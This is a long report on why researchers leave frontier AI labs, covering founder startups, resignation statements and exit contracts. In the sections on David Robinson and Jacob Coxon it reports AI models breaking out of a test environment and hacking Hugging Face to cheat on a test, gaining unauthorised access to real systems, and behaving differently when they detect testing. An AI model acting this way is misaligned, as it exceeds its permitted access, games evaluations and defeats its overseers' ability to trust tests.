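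A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, but said the company had since resolved the problem. Thinking Machines had released one product by then, a tool called Tinker for adapting existing models. Kahn and Goldman add that young labs may struggle to get enough chips because manufacturers put their largest customers first.

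Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left Thinking Machines in July 2026. She said that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, reports that she had been severely ill for months. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI. The theories of leaving treat founders mainly as people comparing offers and leave out how exhausting running a company can be.

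Zoph returned to Google that August as a vice-president of research, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). He had left Google for OpenAI in 2022, co-founded Thinking Machines in 2024 and rejoined OpenAI in January 2026.

Investors have remained interested despite the departures. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was in talks in September to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. The information came from a briefing that Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor, gave its own backers. In November, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко) reported that the company was still preparing the round and that a third of its team had left.

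Bloomberg had reported talks at a $50 billion valuation in late 2025, so losing Zoph and Metz may have lowered the company's valuation. Still, after four co-founders had left, investors were considering a valuation more than three times that of July 2025. They may value Murati and the technology more than the rest of the founding team.

### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. On the same afternoon, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The two events may have had a common cause, but the founders haven't said so.

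Google is both an investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner, so it will share in any success and earn money from the computing power the startup buys. If the law-firm studies are right that losing senior people to a new firm is expensive, the stake is a sensible way to recover some of the loss, though it can't replace the four researchers' help with Google's own models. The arrangement is also much friendlier than Anthropic's split from OpenAI.

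### How often founders go back

The table counts a move to any large AI lab, even if the founder had never worked there before.

| Startup | Main reason for leaving | Known funding | Co-founders who later joined a large lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Safety and governance | $65 billion in its last private round, then a public offering | None of 7 |
| Character.AI, 2021 | Commercial opportunity | $150 million in its 2023 round | Both |
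| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Safety and governance | About $3 billion | 1 of 3 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Unclear | About $2 billion, with more under discussion | 4 of 6 |
| AMI Labs, 2025 | Technical disagreement | About $1 billion | None known |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | Technical disagreement | $1.1 billion | None known |
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | Unclear | Google is an investor | None known |

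The three newest companies have had little time to lose anyone. Of the other four companies' 18 co-founders, seven later joined a large lab. Excluding Anthropic, that is seven of 11 co-founders. All of those seven except Gross returned to a company where they had worked before.

Anthropic's founders have been more loyal than those of the other three, but the company's circumstances were also different. It started before Meta and OpenAI were offering researchers enormous sums, and within a few years it could match its rivals' pay and computing power. Its founders may have stayed because they shared a mission, or because the company did so well that they had no reason to leave. They might have left if it had struggled.

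The theory of complementary assets predicted that founders would return to the labs when money ran short, but Thinking Machines lost its co-founders while it was rich by any ordinary standard. The prediction fits better if what matters is a startup's resources relative to the labs'. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have raised about $7 billion between them, while Anthropic raised nine times that in a single round.

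Founding a startup may withdraw a researcher's labour from the large labs only temporarily. Zoph and Metz were away from OpenAI for about 16 months. Researchers who return may also bring back ideas and contacts from outside.

### The startups nobody writes about

A success rate can't be estimated from seven famous companies, because reporters write about startups that have well-known founders or have raised a lot of money. Someone who spent a year looking for investors and found none is unlikely to appear in any history. Some of the people with "stealth" roles on Evertrace's list may end up this way.

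Suppose 100 researchers leave labs to found startups. Ten become famous, and four of those ten later join a large lab. Someone who looked only at the famous founders would estimate that 40% of all founders later join one, but the overall rate would be 24% if 20 of the other 90 did so and 74% if 70 did.

It's hard to say whether the famous cases make returning to a lab look more or less common than it is. Founders who can't raise money probably need a job sooner, which would make returns more common than the table suggests. But labs make their largest offers to famous people, so an obscure founder with a modest, profitable company may never be offered a billion dollars to return.

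The same gap affects comparisons between motives. Anthropic's success doesn't show that founders who leave over safety do better than those who leave for money, because nobody has counted the safety-minded startups that failed. Fletcher and Khan (2026) ask in *Pathways to AGI* why some alternative AI projects succeeded while others stalled, failed or became part of something larger. Answering that for former lab staff would require listing founders when they leave and checking on all of them a few years later, including those who never found an investor.

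## Resignation statements and interviews: the reasons leavers give

People who resign in protest explain themselves to the public, often in their own words on the day they leave, whereas founders explain their departures mainly to investors and recruits. These resignation statements are the most direct evidence of why people quit AI labs, but the writers chose what to include and knew that reporters and former colleagues would read them closely.

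The seven resignations discussed here took place between May 2023 and October 2026. Three people left OpenAI, two left Anthropic, one left Google and one left Stability AI, which makes image and audio generators. Stability AI isn't a frontier lab as this report uses the term, but the case is useful because the complaint was unusually well defined.

### Objecting to a decision

Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team at Stability AI, resigned in November 2023 because he disagreed with the company's view that training generative models on copyrighted work is "fair use", which under American law requires no permission. His public statement relied on one factor courts consider, whether the copying harms the market for the original. A model trained on songs can produce songs that compete with them, so he didn't see how such training could be fair use.

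His team had trained the company's music generator, Stable Audio, on licensed recordings. He therefore objected to the company's legal position, which much of the industry shared, and not to the product he had built. Early in 2024 he launched Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies that get permission for their training data.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, spent two years at OpenAI working on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave her reasons in an essay for The New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published rules but worried about later ones, because a company that depends on advertising has a growing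 incentive to relax its rules, as she thought Facebook had done.

As alternatives, she suggested that business customers subsidise free users, that an independent body have binding power over how OpenAI uses people's conversations, or that a trust control the data on users' behalf. Newton-Rex and Hitzig both asked for changes that a company could make while still building AI.

### Objecting to how the company is run

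Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In his resignation posts in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. According to TIME, OpenAI had dedicated 20% of its computing resources to the problem the team worked on.

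OpenAI's records of which team used which chips could show whether Leike's team got its share, but the promise was ambiguous. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If it had secured 100 units at that point and 500 two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 4% of the new total. In August 2024, Sam Altman committed at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company", which could include work that Leike's team never did, such as stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers.

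Soon after Leike resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune relied on unnamed people familiar with the team, who may have shared Leike's frustration, but their account is more specific than anything OpenAI has published in reply.

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Robinson's essay for The Atlantic. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. The company had "thrived by trial and error", he wrote, and this was no longer good enough as AI became more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

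Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail one time in 100, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together only one time in a million. It is harder to keep the failures unrelated when an AI system is trying to get past its safeguards, because a trick that defeats one may defeat the others.

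OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems. In the week Robinson went public, it also shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests, which suggests its pre-release checks sometimes work. Robinson's example concerned an earlier stage, when a model is still inside the company but can already do damage.

### Objecting to the technology, or to more than that

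When Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public in May 2023, he wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added that the company had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and already thinking of retirement, so he gave up less by leaving than someone in mid-career would have.

Hinton spoke out because he had changed his forecast. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. In interviews that spring, he said he had changed his mind because of how digital models share knowledge. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each train on different material and then pool the changes to their internal settings, so that every copy learns what any of them has learned. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and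 writing. After decades of trying to imitate the brain, Hinton now suspected that digital systems had a better way of learning. He thought companies shouldn't scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. Of the seven statements, his letter of February 2026 is the least clear about why he left. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, as well as in society at large.

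Sharma did not describe any decision that Anthropic had got wrong or ask the company for anything. Gizmodo read his letter as a hint that Anthropic might not be living up to its image, and criticised a book he had cited, which several writers published under a single pseudonym. The book has no bearing on his charge that people at Anthropic set their values aside under pressure, but without examples, nobody outside the company can investigate that charge.

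### Jacob Coxon's case

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge, worked on pretraining, the stage when a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026). Many of the best-known researchers to leave with a public warning had worked on safety, as Booth (2026) points out in his interview for TIME, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, but Coxon had spent about three years making models more capable.

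On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and helps to build its own successors. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he wrote that people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed their fears in private.

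Coxon told Booth that he left because he had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single breakthrough. His evidence for the acceleration was that OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, after running about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. He feared that if AI could make similar advances in AI research, each advance would speed up the next.

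As evidence that AI was not under control, he cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. He also told Mills that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous.

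Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that both companies responded by pausing some tests while they added monitoring. Anthropic also said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

#### What he had and had not seen

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. His first post said that neither company was acting responsibly. In Anthropic's case, this was a judgement that nobody should be running this race, though it could easily be mistaken for a report of misconduct.

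Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads Coxon in a similar way. She writes that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. By her account, he also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to develop such powerful AI.

He had been at Anthropic for four months, by his own account, and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Nolan reports that Anthropic was then said to be aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, though its shares did not begin trading until 19 November. He kept his OpenAI shares.

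Some critics thought Coxon had left too soon to know much about Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, cites a report that he had joined only in July. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon's own figure is more direct evidence than either. His short stay does little to undermine his forecast, which draws on three years of work at two labs. It is a stronger reason to doubt his description of what people at Anthropic believe, but several of them soon confirmed that description.

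#### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

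Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's research teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to paddo, Marks and a colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Dario Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

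The replies are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but they don't show that the belief is true. Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period, the ten years to 2036, whereas Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Hubinger and Marks shared Coxon's fears but kept working at Anthropic, so fear alone can't explain why he left. They also disagree about what would happen if a careful company dropped out. Suppose two researchers both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks that if their lab closed, a more reckless company would take its place and the risk would rise to 12%, which is a reason to stay. The other thinks the race would slow down and the risk would fall to 9%, which is a reason to leave. But a single researcher can't close a lab, so either choice barely changes the risk, and the decision may depend more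 on what each is willing to be part of.

#### What he asked for

In his posts, Coxon urged lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". According to Gizmodo's *'The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. He told Booth that the leading companies should at least agree not to speed up their use of AI to build better AI, a more modest step. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not told the public what to do about any of this.

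By November, Coxon had a more detailed answer. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) describes a Stanford talk in which he proposed limiting training to 5% of AI computing power. A company with 100,000 chips could then train new models on 5,000 of them and use the rest for other work, mainly running its existing models. An international agency would monitor chips to enforce the limit.

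He had also come to expect little from the companies. He told the audience that they paid "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees wouldn't leave en masse. He thought organising at the national level was more effective than protesting against one company.

When someone asked for career advice, he said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at a frontier lab before self-improving AI took over. This advice is odd because he had urged researchers to reconsider the same work two months earlier, but he may have meant it more as a forecast than as encouragement.

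Stanciuc reports that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, so this report counts his departure as a defection. Coxon told Booth he hoped to help people picture the future, like the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo started. He has also mentioned working for an auditing or transparency organisation.

### The seven compared

| Who left | What the complaint was about | Witnessed or forecast | What they asked for | What they built or ran | Where they went |
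|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023 | The technology | Forecast | No further scaling until developers know they can control AI | Neural-network methods behind current AI | Retirement and public speaking |
| Ed Newton-Rex, Stability AI, 2023 | A decision: the company's position on copyright | Witnessed | Creators' permission before training | The audio team and Stable Audio | Founded Fairly Trained |
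| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | The company's priorities | Mostly witnessed | A company that puts safety first | Co-led the superalignment team | Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Society in general, including the company | Witnessed, but without examples | Nothing specific | A safeguards research team | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | A product decision: advertisements in ChatGPT | A witnessed decision and a forecast of its effects | Other funding, or independent control of users' data | Research on building and pricing models | A research fellowship at Harvard |
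| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | The industry, especially two employers | Colleagues' beliefs witnessed, the danger forecast | Slower development, later a 5% cap on training | Pretraining research, including work on GPT-4o | Public campaigning |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | The company's lack of care | Mostly witnessed | Safeguards like those of nuclear plants | Transparency work on the safety team | Unclear |

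Broader complaints are harder to satisfy. Stability AI could have met Newton-Rex's demand by licensing its training data, but no single company could give Coxon what he wanted, because he thought even the most careful lab was driving the race.

Hinton and Coxon, the two who had advanced the technology itself, relied mostly on forecasts, while the members of OpenAI's safety teams described how the company worked. This may reflect what each group sees at work, since people who train models notice how fast they improve and people who check them notice a shortage of chips or time. With only seven cases, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

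Leike is the only one of the seven known to have gone straight to another frontier lab. He objected to how OpenAI was run, so moving to a better-run lab made sense for him, though moving to another lab would have made no sense for Coxon.

### Why people turn against what they helped to build

The statements and interviews contain six main motives, and most of the seven people had more than one.

- Some changed their forecast. Hinton brought his date for smarter-than-human machines forward by decades. Coxon's change was partly emotional, since he told Booth that it takes time to "fully internalize" a decent chance of everything going wrong.
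- Newton-Rex and Hitzig objected to a particular decision. It gave them a clear date and a clear reason for leaving, but their underlying concerns were probably older.
- Leike thought that his employer was getting in the way of his work. A safety researcher without enough computing power can't do the job they came for, even if the company's leaders say all the right things.
- Some lost trust in the people in charge. Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders that had reached a breaking point, and Coxon doubted that the labs were sincere about slowing down. Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract may belong here too.
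- Some felt responsible for their own contribution. When Booth asked Coxon if he regretted his work, he answered "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. Hinton told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that someone else would have done it.
- Some wanted to speak freely. This was Hinton's stated reason for leaving Google, and Sharma wrote that he wanted to practise "courageous speech".

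Hinton's excuse, that someone else would have done the work anyway, resembles an argument for staying at a lab. If it is true, a researcher is less to blame for having done the work, but also achieves less by stopping. In his posts, Coxon asked researchers whether "it's happening anyway" was a good enough reason to carry on.

Ebaugh's theory of how people leave a role predicts that doubts begin long before the event that prompts a resignation. Leike's long disagreement with his leaders and Coxon's slow change of heart both fit this prediction. But both men described their doubts after they had decided to leave, when it was natural to see those doubts as leading steadily to that decision.

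### Less flattering explanations

A person who publicly resigns on principle may also be settling a score, seeking attention or promoting a new venture. Much of the evidence critics cite for these motives is just as likely if the person is sincere.

Coxon evidently planned the publicity for his announcement. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes, according to paddo. The planning doesn't reveal his motive, because someone who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone would also want as many people as possible to hear about it.

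Coxon's comments to Mills are more informative, because he volunteered that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. This made his story less dramatic, so a person who cared only about attention would have had no reason to say it.

Some people suspected a marketing ploy, reasoning that frightening claims about AI make the companies that build it look powerful. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, so he had no direct stake in its value. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too, and a ban on improving AI models would presumably lower the value of its shares. Gizmodo remarked that he would have more career options after his posts. That is true, but he could probably have earned far more by staying in pretraining.

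Grievance is hardest to rule out in Leike's case. His team had competed for computing power and lost, which would annoy researchers on any team. It would help to know whether he also objected when other teams' safety work lacked computing power, and whether he had raised the problem before it affected his own team. Robinson praised his colleagues and Hinton praised Google, which makes resentment less likely, but resentful people can also be polite. Even if Leike was resentful, his complaint about computing power could still have been right.

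Newton-Rex's venture, Fairly Trained, benefits if companies worry about unlicensed data, which raises the question of whether he was already planning it when he resigned. Emails or registration papers from before November 2023 could show whether he was, but they wouldn't show that he was insincere, because a person who believes in a cause may well plan to work for it. A stricter test is whether critics stick to their principles when doing so is against their interests. Newton-Rex would pass it by refusing to certify a well-known company that fell short of Fairly Trained's standards, and Leike by criticising Anthropic if it ever denied his research enough computing power.

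### People who left quietly, and people who stayed

Most leavers never publish a statement, so the main evidence of their reasons comes from interviews. The DeepMind staff who spoke to Fortune for its August 2026 article on the company's staff losses talked about pay, morale and the turn from research to products. A former OpenAI researcher thought money was the main reason people had left Thinking Machines Lab. Lilian Weng left that company because of her health. None of them described a moral objection to building AI.

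Reporters can interview only people who are willing to talk, and those who explain why their colleagues left are partly guessing. People may also give an employer or a reporter the reason least likely to cause trouble. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (James Zarandona and Michael Camuso, 1985) compared the reasons people gave when they left a job with those they gave 18 months later. The share who cited pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%, while the share who blamed their supervisor rose from 4% to 24%.

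If AI researchers resemble the people in that study, interviews at the time of leaving exaggerate the importance of pay and understate distrust of leaders. But rival labs were offering some researchers many times their salary, and few people in the study can have had such offers, so pay probably explains a larger share of departures in AI.

Coxon's account of his colleagues is useful evidence about people who stay. He told Booth that he had discussed his decision with many of them, and that they broadly agreed the industry's course was risky. He said they stayed out of a kind of fatalism, having accepted that the race was happening and decided that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. At OpenAI, he added, people discussed this more guardedly because they feared leaks, and many more employees were there "just for money" or had not thought about the stakes. This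 is one person's impression of two workplaces, and an anonymous survey at both companies could easily contradict it.

A petition gives a rough idea of how common such worries are. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300, perhaps because people continued to sign. That would be about 6% of the 20,900 researchers and engineers that Zeki tracked at ten companies, if all the signers were in that group. Some signers probably had other jobs, and many people who agreed with the petition may not have signed it. Even so, far more employees signed than have publicly resigned.

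Concern about extinction is also older than the recent resignations. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and the figure rose to 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. The survey was not limited to lab employees, and only about 17% of those contacted replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true figures were lower. The survey nevertheless suggests that a researcher can put the risk at 5% and keep working in the field for years.

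There seems to be no published survey of people who have left frontier labs. The nearest substitutes are petitions, which record only the views of people who agree with them, and general surveys, which rarely include a question about whether the respondent has considered quitting.

### Why the public critics are a poor sample

OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025. If it lost 18% of them a year, the rate implied by SignalFire's older figures, about 720 people would leave annually. Leike, Hitzig and Robinson left over nearly two and a half years. They were not OpenAI's only public critics, but even 30 critics would be a small share of everyone who left.

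People with a moral objection are also much more likely to publish their reasons. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, ten over safety and 90 for other reasons. Five of the ten publish a statement about safety, and one of the 90 publishes a complaint, perhaps about a bad manager. Five of the six public statements are then about safety, even though only ten of the 100 people left over it.

News coverage also distorts the sample. Reporters would have written about Hinton whatever reason he gave, because he was already famous. Coxon was not famous, but his posts reached a much larger audience than Leike's or Sharma's, which he attributed mainly to good timing. Someone who published a similar warning in a quieter week may have gone almost unnoticed.

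But public statements also undercount the people who leave over safety. In the invented example, five of the ten said nothing. People who stay silent may want another job in the industry or think a public fight would do more harm than good. Hinton could speak without worrying about his next employer, which might be harder for a 30-year-old with a mortgage.

A better study would contact everyone who had left a particular team, perhaps two years later, and ask them the same questions in confidence. OpenAI's long-term safety staff would be a good choice, since many of them left in 2024. Leike's reasons are well known, but most of the others have said much less, and some may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say.

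## Contracts and laws: what leavers give up and what they may say

A researcher who quits a lab to teach in a school and never mentions the lab again has few legal worries, but loses any unvested shares and must keep the company's secrets. A researcher who joins or founds a competitor may have to wait months before starting work, or defend a lawsuit. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI and wanted to stay free to criticise it risked losing shares they had already earned.

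Contracts, court files and statutes show what a company could do to people who leave. They are weaker evidence of what companies actually do, because most people comply with what they sign, which leaves no court record.

### Waiting in London

Google DeepMind is based in London, and British courts will enforce a non-compete agreement if it is a reasonable way to protect a legitimate business interest. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider anonymously that the length of DeepMind's agreements depends on seniority and role. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) adds that people on key projects such as Gemini may have to wait months before joining a rival, and that some senior researchers spend a full year on paid "garden leave". Google defended the agreements as standard.

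A person on garden leave, in the strict sense, is still employed and paid but may not work for anyone else. A non-compete takes effect after the job ends, often without pay. Both delay the researcher's move to a rival so that the lab's secrets are less useful by then. If what a researcher knows loses half its value every six months, to use an invented rate, it will have lost three quarters of its value after a year. The researcher's own skills also become outdated during that year.

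Garden leave can also delay criticism. Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty until the job ends, so someone who published an essay criticizing the company during the leave could lose the remaining pay.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, complained publicly in 2025 that DeepMind staff kept contacting him in despair about their contracts. Microsoft was recruiting from DeepMind, so he had an interest in the matter, but startups have made the same complaint. Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, reports that Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter in September 2026, signed by twenty founders, against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave.

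Lyon (2026) reports in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* that the heads of companies including Synthesia and ElevenLabs wrote to the government, calling non-competes "a classic collective action problem". Each company gains by restricting where its own staff can go but loses because its competitors do the same. None wants to stop first, since it would lose people without being able to hire any faster.

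The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses on 9 October 2026. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) had already invited comments on possible reforms, but *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no detail about what the new law would do. The Budget later that month added little detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. DeepMind can therefore still enforce a reasonable non-compete.

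A ban on non-competes that applied only below a certain salary would not help AI researchers. A ban that covered only non-competes might not help them either, because firms could turn to longer garden leave, as Ward-Brennan (2026) warns in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. For example, a company could replace three months' notice and a nine-month non-compete with twelve months' notice. The researcher would draw a salary throughout, but a startup that wanted to hire them would still wait a year. Lyon reports that some finance and technology companies already require as much as 18 months' notice. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will look at notice periods as well.

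### Suing over secrets in California

California, by contrast, voids contracts that stop someone from practising a lawful profession or trade, under Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872. There are narrow exceptions. For example, a founder who sells a company can still sign an enforceable promise not to compete with the buyer. Since 2024 the state has also treated non-competes as void wherever the employee signed them. That might help a DeepMind researcher who moves to San Francisco, though a British court would not have to follow Californian law.

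The studies that found fewer spin-outs in American states with strict enforcement suggest that this freedom matters to founders. Сизов reports that British startups and investors think it puts them at a disadvantage.

A Californian lab has to rely mainly on trade-secret law to keep its knowledge from a rival. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. In a trade-secret case, the company has to show that someone improperly took, disclosed or used particular information, whereas suing over a non-compete is fairly simple because the new job is itself the breach. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual-property law gives their technology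 little protection.

xAI's case against OpenAI shows how difficult they can be to win. xAI sued in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports, she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had pointed instead to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

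xAI then asked for six months to investigate. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused, saying that xAI should have looked into the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The revised case centred on Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given OpenAI a presentation while it was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026 Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed its secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI had induced him to take any. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) recounts her reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that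 xAI can't file it again and could revive it only through a successful appeal. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate case against Li.

AI researchers often leave in groups. Under the February ruling, a group departure alone does not show that the new employer stole anything.

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026 over hardware designs rather than AI models, and the case was still going on in late October. Apple alleges that one former employee kept a company laptop and exploited a login bug to download dozens of confidential files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). In August Apple said that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, and alleged "misappropriation at the organizational level", as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*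 reports. OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, and the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

A forensic inspection can find copied files but not what a researcher remembers. If a researcher steers a new employer away from an approach that failed at the old lab, the old lab has lost something valuable and will almost certainly never be able to prove it.

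Even a weak lawsuit can deter people from leaving. OpenAI could afford to fight xAI for nine months, but a startup with five employees might not survive that, and its investors would be aware of the risk.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Critics at OpenAI faced a different kind of contract. Staff held units that gave them a share of the company's profits, and the terms let OpenAI cancel even vested units if a leaver did not sign a release within 60 days. The news site Vox reported on 17 May 2024 that the exit papers also contained a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI and barred people from mentioning that the promise existed.

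OpenAI had a second form of leverage. Because it was a private company, staff could usually sell their units only in sales that it organised. It could exclude someone from those sales, which would make their units nearly worthless, at least temporarily.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put his OpenAI shares at risk. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that the shares were hard to value but probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put them at about $1.7 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put them at nearly $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement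 he had signed when he joined.

OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel shares. He may have signed them without reading that part, but the documents make it hard to attribute the clause to a junior lawyer's mistake. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

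Kokotajlo therefore did not lose the shares.

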